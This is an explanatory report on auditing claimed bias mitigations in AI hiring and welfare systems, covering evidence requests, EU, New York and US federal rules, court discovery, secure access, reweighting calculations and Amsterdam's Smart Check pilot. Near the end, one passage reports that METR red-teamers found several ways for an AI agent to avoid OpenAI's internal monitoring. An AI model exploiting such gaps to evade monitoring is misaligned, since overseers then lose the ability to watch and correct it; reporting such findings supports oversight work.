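Copying the model is a poor substitute for access to it. In the parole case, auditors needed about 160% more data before at least 90% of their estimates fell inside the interval. The method also relies on accurate information about how the provider built the model, which would have to include any mitigation being checked.

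The simulations were favourable to auditors in some ways. Zaccour and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew everyone's race and true outcome, compared only two groups at a time, and introduced each problem separately. The strongest disparities were also artificial. The results are about measuring a disparity in one model, so an auditor who wants to know whether a mitigation reduced the disparity needs the same data for the baseline.

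### When time or access is short

The most urgent request is for the provider to keep the baseline model, its settings and its test records. The provider can supply most other items later, but it may not be able to recreate a version it has deleted.

Next, the auditor should ask the provider to run both versions on the same applicants and report how many men and women passed and failed under each. For one job, that is eight numbers, which reveal no trade secrets and little about any individual. If the ratio of women's pass rate to men's hardly differs between the versions, there is no improvement to explain and the auditor may not need the training data. An employer that hires for many jobs should get separate figures for each, since pooled figures can hide disparities.

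The change log comes third because it lists the other changes that might explain an improvement. After receiving these items, the auditor can ask to query both versions independently, so they don't have to trust the provider's totals. Training data and model weights take longer to negotiate and analyse. They become a priority when the claim is about how the mitigation works, or when the auditor needs to know whether the effect would last through further training.

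If the provider has deleted the baseline, the best substitutes are its individual scores from the original tests, and the data and settings needed to retrain it. A retrained baseline may differ somewhat from the original, so the auditor should check that it reproduces the old test results before relying on it.

### What providers disclose in practice

Published documents seldom contain these items. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that US state and local governments use when buying AI systems. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, publishes many of the completed forms. The researchers scored 39 of them for level of disclosure on a scale of 1 to 3, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

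Vendors were most forthcoming about the purpose of their products, for which 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Performance results were missing from 21 forms, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No answer about performance metrics got the top score, which required both methods and results. In the ranking above, most of these answers would be assertions or thin summaries.

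The interviews suggest why. Some vendors treated the form as marketing, and some feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests. One vendor said of its methods, "that's our edge." Others had built their products on another company's model and did not know what data had gone into it. These vendors had chosen to take part in a transparency scheme, so others may disclose even less. But a vendor might share more in a confidential audit than on a form that its competitors can read.

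Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation. One vendor wrote that it managed algorithmic bias through "a mandatory human review process". An auditor could ask who reviews which decisions, how often reviewers overturn them, and what the impact ratio is before and after review. These questions are harder to answer vaguely than a general request to describe bias controls.

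Developers of language models also leave large gaps in their documentation. For a German public-sector benchmark, *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) searched the websites, model cards and technical papers of 13 providers for information about 39 models. It scored each of 21 topics as 0 for no information, 1 for partial information or 2 for clear information. It found nothing on bias mitigation for 15 models (38.5%). Only seven models had full documentation of how the provider had obtained and selected the data. Providers that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly worse on training and data than those that had not (45.1% against 51.2% of the available points). The paper suggests that this is partly because more of the non-signatories publish their models' weights.

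The bias question covered only methods for addressing bias in the training data. A provider could score 0 and still have a filter that reduces bias in the outputs, or score 2 for describing a method that does not work. Many of the models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 2, are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones. Still, the figures suggest that a company building a screener on someone else's model may find little public information to pass on to an auditor.

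### What training-data disclosures leave open

More disclosure might not solve the problem. Shen and colleagues identify three fallacies in policies that require AI developers to disclose information about their training data, as California and the European Union do in some cases. Each fallacy is a gap between what a policy is meant to achieve and what it actually achieves.

The specification gap arises when the required information is not enough to answer the question that motivated the policy. To judge whether training data represent a population, an auditor needs the full dataset or a large random sample, and a published summary provides neither. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither sufficient nor necessary for an unbiased model. The screener's data might contain equal numbers of men and women, but if past recruiters favoured men, a model trained on their decisions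 could too. And reweighting can reduce the bias of a model trained on unrepresentative data.

The enforcement gap arises when nobody checks the disclosures. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A and C content on their food labels, which advocates of AI transparency often cite as a model. The agency later gave up checking by random sampling. Training data are harder to check than vitamins, because an auditor can learn little about them from the finished model. The auditor has to find out whether the provider really used the data it disclosed, and whether it disclosed everything it used. Omissions are especially difficult to find, since the auditor may not know what to look for. The screener's provider could hand over the reweighted applications and leave out another batch that it had used without reweighting.

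The impact gap arises when accurate disclosure changes nothing. After US law required food companies to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies faced less risk from declaring too much than too little. Shen and colleagues expect some AI developers to respond similarly, for instance by listing thousands of data sources without indicating which ones matter. A provider could do the same to an auditor by delivering an enormous archive. To guard against this, the auditor can attach a question to each item in the request and ask the provider to identify the file that answers it.

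## Obtaining the information: laws, contracts, courts and secure access

An auditor can ask any provider for the baseline model, the change log and the test records. The provider can refuse unless a law, a contract or a court order requires it to comply. Laws, contracts and court orders give different people rights to different material.

| Route | Who may ask | For what | From when | Enough to check a mitigation? |
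|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National authorities and, for some systems, the EU's AI Office | Documentation, training and test data, sometimes source code | For hiring tools, in practice from 2 December 2027 | Often, if the provider has kept the baseline model |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Anyone can read the published summary | Selection rates and impact ratios | 5 July 2023 | No |
| US memorandum M-26-04 | Federal agencies that buy language models | Summary documents, and more if the agency wants it | 11 December 2025, for two years | Rarely, and it concerns ideological bias |
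| Private contract | The buyer | Whatever the provider agrees to supply | The date in the contract | Yes, if the terms cover both versions |
| US lawsuit | The parties, through the court | Evidence relevant to the claim | Once the court lets the parties demand evidence | Sometimes, after a long dispute |

### What EU law makes providers record

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, education and welfare. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of such a system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must also take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" these biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and,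 as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

For the invented résumé screener, reweighting past applications would be a measure of this kind, but lowering the passing score probably would not, because Article 10 is about data. The article doesn't specify a fairness metric or how much a mitigation has to achieve.

The provider also has to keep technical documentation. The European Commission's published text of *Annex IV* lists the contents, which include much of what an auditor would request.

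| Required content | What an auditor could check on the screener |
|---|---|
| The version, its relation to earlier versions, and relevant changes over the system's life | Whether anything else changed in the release that introduced the reweighting |
| Key design choices, what the system optimises for, and trade-offs made to comply with the Act | Whether the provider gave up accuracy to narrow the gap |
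| The origin and main characteristics of the training data, and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them | Which past applications went into training |
| Measures of potentially discriminatory impacts, test logs, and dated and signed test reports | Whether the 0.70 and the 0.90 came from comparable tests, and who vouched for them |
| Accuracy for specific groups | Whether the screener makes more mistakes about women than about men |

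A provider that complied would tell the authorities far more than most vendors in Kuehnert and colleagues' study disclosed on their public forms. But the list does not include a working copy of the earlier version, each applicant's score or an ablation. The screener's provider could delete version 1 and still describe it accurately in its documentation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, also lets small and medium-sized companies, and those slightly larger, supply less detail by using a simplified form. The authorities' certified assessors must accept this form.

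### When the duties start and who can see the records

The Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

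Under this exemption, if the screener's provider retrains the model on reweighted data in 2028, somebody will have to decide whether that is a significant change in design. If it is not, the provider may never have to document the mitigation under the Act.

*Article 74*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, gives powers to market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check products already on sale. A provider must give them full access to its documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. They can demand source code only with a reasoned request, and only if two conditions hold:

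- They need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- They have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

This order makes sense for a claim about reweighting, because the authority would learn more from the data and their weights than from most of the code. But the article does not mention the model's weights or earlier versions of the system. An authority would have to argue that it needs the baseline model because it cannot establish from the documents what caused the improvement.

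The powers in Article 74 also started before there was much to use them on. They have applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify a hiring tool as high-risk and require its provider to keep the documents start 16 months later.

Under the Omnibus, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, takes over supervision of some systems. These include most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If the screener's provider used another company's language model, a national authority would normally still supervise the screener.

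The AI Office can order a company to explain its system and give access to it. It can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. It can also require a company to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance, which might prevent a baseline model from being deleted if the order arrives in time.

The AI Office can ask for information through a "simple request" or a formal decision. A company may decline a simple request, but risks a fine if it answers incorrectly or misleadingly. It must answer a formal decision, and can also be fined for an incomplete reply. An auditor worried about selective disclosure would therefore want the AI Office to use a formal decision.

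Equality bodies can obtain documentation indirectly. Under the Omnibus, a public body that enforces non-discrimination law can ask the market surveillance authority for any documentation that exists under the Act and that the body needs for its work. The authority must, if necessary, get the documentation from the provider or deployer.

In 2025 the Dutch and French equality bodies each ruled that Facebook's delivery of job advertisements discriminated by gender. Both had evidence from the campaign group Global Witness. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that women made up 93% of the audience for preschool-teacher advertisements in France and 6% of the audience for mechanic advertisements. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French ruling and argued that its algorithms simply look for the people most interested in an advertisement.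 Outsiders had established the disparity from the results alone, but if Meta announced a fix, an equality body would need internal records to learn what had changed.

Job applicants, journalists and independent researchers get no comparable access to the technical documentation. Napolitano also points out that most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so outsiders often won't have checked a mitigation before the system goes on sale.

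### Sensitive data that an auditor may not see

Checking for racial bias usually requires data on race. EU law gives special protection to data on race, health, religion and some other characteristics, but not to data on whether someone is a man or a woman. The Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) lets providers and deployers use specially protected data to detect and correct bias where strictly necessary. According to one of its recitals, lawmakers extended this permission to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk category because bias can arise there too.

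The provider may use sensitive data only if it cannot detect and correct the bias with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. Providers should often be able to show this, since Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records made every existing disparity look smaller. The provider must also keep the sensitive data from all other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

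These conditions protect applicants but make an audit harder. Suppose the screener's provider uses data on race to find a gap, reweights its training data and then deletes the data on race as the law requires. An auditor who arrives six months later can't recompute either ratio, and the permission has no exception that would have let an outside auditor see the records earlier.

The provider can avoid much of this problem by saving totals before it deletes anything. For each version of the screener, it would record how many applicants of each race passed and failed. If the groups are large, these totals reveal almost nothing about any individual. An auditor appointed early enough could write the program that produces them, and the provider could run it without showing the auditor any records.

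### The draft European standard on bias

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. A provider that follows a harmonised standard (one the EU has formally recognised) is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists a November 2026 edition. The draft covers bias in the data used to build or assess a system and bias from choices in the algorithm's design.

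The draft opened for public comment in October 2026. According to Napolitano, it requires the provider to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a measure for each risk, and set its tolerance for error before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" within the technical documentation. Testing must show that a system is acceptable, whereas a laxer standard might presume that it is until someone proves otherwise. A screener tested on only 500 men and 500 women might therefore fail despite a ratio of 0.90.

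The provider chooses the measure, so a successful result needs careful reading. Napolitano imagines 100 applicants in blue shoes, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 in red shoes, of whom 20 are. A hiring tool that must find 80% of the qualified people in each group recommends 40 blue-shoe and 16 red-shoe applicants. It meets its target, but its impact ratio is 0.40. A bias profile that reported only the target would not reveal that ratio.

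The draft requires tests of the data and the system's output, but only recommends tests of real-world outcomes. To confirm an improvement from a profile, readers would also need it to include results from the same tests on the earlier version. Only the provider and the authorities would see the profile.

Critics may have little influence on the first edition of the standard. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European bodies responsible for it, temporarily adopted a faster procedure for AI standards. If the consultation on a draft ends positively, they skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next edition. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) calls for more openness about how such standards are developed.

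### New York City publishes results, not causes

New York City's Local Law 144 is much narrower. It requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor carry out a bias audit of the tools every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city that they use such a tool. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.40, though other discrimination laws still apply. It also does not require the auditor to examine the training data, compare versions or work out why a disparity exists.

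Comparing two annual summaries would not fill that gap. The screener's ratio might rise from 0.70 one year to 0.90 the next because the applicants, the jobs or the passing score changed.

Many employers have published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The city's rules cover only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no report therefore can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool falls outside the rules.

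*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (New York State Comptroller, 2025) examines how New York City enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Rejected applicants seldom know that an automated tool was involved, so a system that relies on complaints is likely to miss most violations.

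### Federal purchasing and ideological bias

A buyer can demand information as a condition of sale, and the US government is a very large buyer. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-26-04, sets out what federal agencies should ask for when they buy large language models.

It addresses ideological bias and carries out an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires models to be truthful on factual questions and politically neutral. An agency could comply fully without learning whether a model passes fewer women than men, though some of the documents might help someone check this.

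Vought sets two levels of documentation. At a minimum, agencies must ask for:

- the acceptable use policy;
- cards that summarise the model, the system or the data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for enhanced documentation, such as system instructions, the types of output that filters block, the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests, and any controls that a reseller has added. The requests should be directly relevant to the two principles.

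The minimum documents would rarely be enough to check a mitigation, because they are summaries on the ranking from assertion to rerun. The enhanced documents could be enough when the mitigation is a system instruction. An agency with the old and new instructions, and permission to run the model under each, could measure the difference itself. These documents would not be enough for a change in training, because the agency would have no earlier model to compare with the current one.

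Agencies should also avoid, "where practicable", forcing a vendor to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. An auditor could still compare two versions of a model by querying them, but the advice makes it harder to examine the model's activations or test whether further training brings a bias back.

The memorandum applies to purchases that agencies announced after 11 December 2025. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their policies, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. Agencies should add the new terms to existing contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before they use an option to extend a contract.

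Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that memorandum M-26-04 lets vendors evaluate themselves and treats existing contracts leniently. The memorandum doesn't specify how detailed a model card has to be, and Hickok gives the example of a card for xAI's Grok 4.1 that does not contain the word "bias". Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, campaigns for independent evaluation in government purchasing, so the criticism comes from an interested party. It is still right about the text, because M-26-04 calls for the vendor's own test results and does not require anyone else to repeat the tests. By Hickok's account, an earlier memorandum, M-25-22, does call for independent evaluation. M-26-04 complements rather than replaces it, so an agency still has grounds to insist on independent evaluation.

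### Contracts between companies

Private buyers can write better terms than these. An employer buying the screener could require the provider to keep each old version for two years, announce changes in advance, supply a change log, and let an auditor run the same applicants through two versions. The best time to ask is before signing, while the provider still wants the sale. A small employer may have to accept the provider's standard contract, but it can still ask whether larger customers have got such terms.

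If the screener runs on another company's language model, the screener's provider may need a similar contract with that company. The Omnibus requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the AI Act. The rule exempts free and open-source tools other than general-purpose models. It will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk duties.

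### California's two auditing bills

Belsky (2026), in *California creates independent AI auditors*, reported in October on California's effort to create independent oversight of AI in workplaces, centred on two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors and let people report auditors for misconduct. SB 813, as its sponsor introduced it that year, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits.

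Legislators can rewrite a bill completely before the final vote, so the 2025 wording may not match what either bill now provides. It matters whether the final text gives auditors rights or only sets rules for them. A register of auditors can help a buyer avoid an incompetent or conflicted one, but it does not require a provider to hand over its baseline model unless the law also creates that duty and sets a date for it.

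### How evidence gets stuck in court

In a lawsuit, a court can order a party to produce material that no regulator or buyer has obtained. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, studied how companies resist such orders. Some companies argue that the other side has not shown why it needs the material. Others invoke trade secrets, privacy or cost, regardless of need. Together, these arguments can leave a claimant having to justify the request with information that only the company has.

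Disputes over DNA software show that a published description can omit important details of how a system works. TrueAllele estimates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect. In 2015 a California court refused a defendant access to its source code, partly because published descriptions already explained the method. In 2021 a New Jersey court granted access under a protective order, which restricts who may see the material and how they may use it. The defence had pointed to a similar program, FST. Experts who inspected FST's code had found that it dropped some of the less informative DNA data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The published method had not mentioned this.

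The California court had also relied on validation studies. The New Jersey court noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies put before it. Cen and colleagues traced 24 proceedings in which defendants sought TrueAllele's code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. A provider that describes its reweighting method and cites its own tests offers much the same evidence. The description might be accurate and still omit a threshold or data-cleaning rule that changes the result.

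In a hiring case, several organisations may hold parts of the evidence. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. In May 2025, a federal court in California let the age claim go ahead on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. This preliminary ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminate. Workday says its customers control their own hiring decisions.

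The table divides the evidence in such a case by who could withhold each item. It does not show what the court has ruled.

| Evidence | Who can withhold it | Likely objection | Why a check of a mitigation needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and model versions | Workday | They are trade secrets, and a description of the method is enough | To find out what changed, and to run the old and new versions side by side |
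| Applicants' outcomes | Employers, and Workday where it stores their records | The records are private, belong to the customer or cost too much to extract | To measure the disparity among real applicants before and after the change |
| Employers' settings | Employers, and Workday where its system logs them | Each employer made its own choices, so no common practice exists | To separate the effect of the model from that of a new cut-off or a feature someone switched off |

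In July 2025 the court ordered Workday to list the customers that had enabled certain features from HiredScore, a recruitment company that Workday had bought. Such a list shows where to look for the rest of the evidence, but it doesn't contain anyone's results or the cut-offs each employer used.

Cen and colleagues warn that evidence is harder to get when the developer is not a party to the case, such as when an applicant sues an employer that bought the developer's software, because courts protect outsiders more strongly. In Mobley's case, the developer is the defendant and the outsiders are thousands of employers, each of which may hold records that nobody else has. Suing only the developer or only the employers leaves part of the evidence with an organisation that can more easily resist handing it over.

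A court order to preserve old model versions may come too late, so a claimant should ask for preservation in the first letter. When court-ordered disclosure exposes clear flaws, the case often settles, which may leave the public without any findings. But a settlement can also create new access to information, as Meta's settlement over housing advertisements did.

### Access that protects secrets and privacy

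Providers have real secrets, and the people in their data have a right to privacy, but some items put these at more risk than others. Pass counts for two versions reveal very little, while thousands of full résumés are highly personal, and a copy of the weights could let a competitor reproduce the product. The auditor can therefore accept tighter restrictions on the résumés and weights than on the pass counts.

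Cen and colleagues argue that one form of access can often replace another. If a company will not release a model's internals, a claimant may learn as much from queries, users' logs and enough computing power to run a large test. For the screener, querying both versions could often replace examining the weights, though it would work less well for questions about how the mitigation operates inside the model.

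The provider can arrange this through a research interface, keeping both versions on its own computers while the auditor sends inputs over a secure connection. Article 74 provides for this kind of remote access by EU authorities. The provider can limit the number of queries to prevent anyone from copying the model, but the limit has to let the auditor test several thousand applicants under each version. The auditor also needs some assurance that the interface runs the same versions that the claim is about.

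On-site review suits material that must not leave the building. The auditor reads the training data, code or change log on the provider's machine, takes notes and leaves without copies. It's slower than working from a copy, and the auditor depends on the provider for software and computing power. An auditor who needs only totals can instead send a program for the provider to run. For large groups, the provider can also add random noise to the totals to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues found that these totals stay reliable.

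Confidentiality terms cover what the auditor learns by any of these means. Article 74 binds EU authorities to confidentiality, courts can issue protective orders like the one in New Jersey, and private auditors sign agreements. These terms should protect the provider's secrets without preventing the auditor from publishing its conclusions. An auditor can agree not to publish the weight of each past application, but should keep the right to publish the impact ratios, the versions tested and a list of anything the provider withheld.

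Auditors of AI safety have recently gained greater access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can require narrow redactions in their reports but has no veto. A month later, OpenAI made agreements with four outside assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

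Deep access of this kind has already revealed problems that queries to a finished model would have missed. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported that two researchers spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that some training runs were not monitored when their work began.

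None of these evaluators was checking a bias mitigation. A small hiring-software company could hardly host a permanent team, but it could give one auditor a desk for a week, with both versions of the screener, the change log and someone to answer questions. After the three precedents from 2026, a provider that says even this is impossible should have to explain why its secrets are harder to protect than those of the leading AI laboratories.

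## Checking a mitigation made in the training data

A provider can change its training data exactly as it says and still end up with a model that is no fairer. The auditor therefore has to check both the data and the model trained on them. Each training record has a label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. In the screener's data, the label is a past recruiter's judgment of whether an applicant was suitable. The table covers five common ways to change such data.

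| Mitigation | What the provider does | Records of the change | Test of whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Makes some records count more than others in training | The weight of each record, and the training code that uses the weights | Train again with every weight set to 1, and compare the two models on the same applicants |
| Resampling | Repeats some records or leaves some out | How often each record appears in the final training set | Train on the original set, and compare the two models on applicants who are in neither set |
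| Correcting labels | Changes verdicts that it considers wrong | The old and new label of each record, with the reason | Have independent raters judge a sample of résumés without knowing the applicants' sex, and compare both models with their verdicts |
| Removing proxies | Deletes inputs that reveal sex | The inputs of both versions | Try to predict sex from the remaining inputs, then compare the two models' decisions |
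| Changing the outcome | Trains the model to predict something else, such as later job performance | Definitions of both outcomes, and the alternatives that the provider considered | Compare both models against a separate measure of what the employer really wants |

Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. The provider should train each version several times. The auditor can then check whether the difference between the versions is larger than the differences among runs of the same version.

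A provider that resamples its data may copy records before it sets some aside for testing. The same person can then appear in both the training and the test data, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. The auditor can search the two datasets for matching records.

When a provider has corrected labels, it matters which records it reviewed. If it reviewed only the records of women whom recruiters had rejected, it could find mistakes against women but none in their favour. A random sample of all applicants would give a fairer picture.

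Removing an input can make a model worse for the group the removal was meant to help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* compares two versions of a clinical risk score, one with race and one without. The version without race underestimated the risk for Black participants, who made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half when the score left out race and 74.4% when it included race. One explanation is that family medical history was reported less completely for Black participants, and the score could correct for this only if it included race. A shorter list of inputs therefore shows that the provider removed something, but the auditor still has to compare the models to find out whether the removal helped.

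### The reweighting calculation

Suppose the screener's training data contain 600 men, of whom recruiters labelled 300 suitable, and 400 women, of whom they labelled 120 suitable. The favourable label went to 50% of the men, 30% of the women and 42% of all applicants. The usual formula for reweighting is:

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of sex and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it.

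| Records | Number | Calculation | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men labelled suitable | 300 | 0.60 × 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.84 | 252 |
| Men labelled unsuitable | 300 | 0.60 × 0.58 / 0.30 | 1.16 | 348 |
| Women labelled suitable | 120 | 0.40 × 0.42 / 0.12 | 1.40 | 168 |
| Women labelled unsuitable | 280 | 0.40 × 0.58 / 0.28 | 0.83 | 232 |

The weighted share of people labelled suitable is now 42% for both men (252/600) and women (168/400). During training, the learning algorithm multiplies the model's error on each record by that record's weight, so an error on a woman labelled suitable counts 1.67 times as much as the same error on a man labelled suitable.

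An auditor can check the weights from the four counts alone, without seeing any personal data. If the weights and counts don't match, the provider may have used a different formula or handed over a different set of records. The auditor also needs to read the relevant code or watch a training run, because the weights can be correct even if the training program never used them.

### What equal rates in the data leave open

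The formula treats every label as correct. Suppose 80 of the 280 women labelled unsuitable could have done the job, but recruiters rejected them because of long career breaks. Reweighting leaves those 80 labels unchanged and counts each one as 0.83 of a record, so the model can still learn to reject women with career breaks. If the provider corrected the 80 labels instead, 200 of the 400 women would be labelled suitable, the same 50% as the men. The formula would then give every record a weight of 1, so the data would need no reweighting.

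Proxies for sex, such as career breaks, can also remain in the training data. The weights equalise the totals for women and men, but not the results for every group of women. A model that never receives an applicant's sex may still score women with career breaks very low and other women higher than before. The overall ratio would then improve even though women with career breaks gained nothing.

Finally, the 42% describes the training records, not the model's decisions. The screener passes only about 28% of men, so the pass rates for men and women depend on how many of each get high scores. Two groups can have the same share of suitable applicants and still have different shares at the top of the ranking. The weights may also have little effect on a very flexible model. If it already fits almost every training record, there is hardly any error for the weights to multiply.

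### Reweighting in Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and gave outsiders unusually good access to the results. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, so being selected by mistake was harmful.

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes an investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam trained the model on 3,400 past welfare investigations. The model used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them, such as postcodes.

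The labels were a weak point. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city admitted that its staff's judgements of what was "investigation worthy" were open to interpretation. More than half of the training records had this label, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then investigated the flagged cases again, without consequences for the applicants. The comparison between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants depended heavily on the choice of measure.

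| Measure for the first model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, the model also wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women.

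The city then reweighted the data by Western and non-Western nationality. Among applicants labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applicants without that label, it did the reverse. The formula above produces this pattern when non-Western applicants are labelled investigation-worthy more often than Western applicants.

In tests before the pilot, the mitigated model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate, as intended. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially. The difference between full-time parents and other applicants also widened, and the disadvantage for men remained.

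Amsterdam described the model in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms. In the entry, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city states that the model treats groups more equally "than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics. "Now" refers to the decisions of caseworkers, who had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. To check the reweighting, an auditor would need a comparison with the first model. The statement was still in the entry after an edit in September 2025, although the entry also marks the system as out of use.

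The city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in a 2023 pilot, which ran from April to July according to the register and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The bias was now reversed, with the model wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The model also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

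Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the score needed for a flag was too low, which would explain the extra investigations but not the reversal. Chance may have played a part. For example, if 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

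The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier tests. Running the first model on the pilot applications, as with the screener's autumn applicants, would help separate the effect of that difference from the effect of the reweighting. But someone would then have to investigate the applications that only the first model flagged.

### What the access to Smart Check made possible

The city answered a public records request with documents, code and several versions of the model. European privacy law prevented it from releasing the applicants' records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself. It returned the total numbers of correct and incorrect decisions for eight groupings, such as sex, citizenship and parenthood. These totals covered the training and test data, applications from before the pilot and applications in the pilot, for the model before and after reweighting.

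The journalists used this material to confirm the first bias and measure what the reweighting had changed. They also found that the model wrongly flagged parents more often, a bias the city had not tested for.

The arrangement depended on trust, because the city could have returned false totals. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with unpublished internal reports. The city also could not recreate its division of the records into training and test data. Providers can avoid this problem by saving a list of the records in each set. Without one, an auditor may end up testing a model on records it was trained on. The city's new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were the same.

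### When the predicted outcome causes the bias

Reweighting cannot help much if the model predicts the wrong thing. A well-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

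The researchers had records from a large hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They also had the algorithm's inputs and scores, and knew which outcome it predicted. Race was not an input. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

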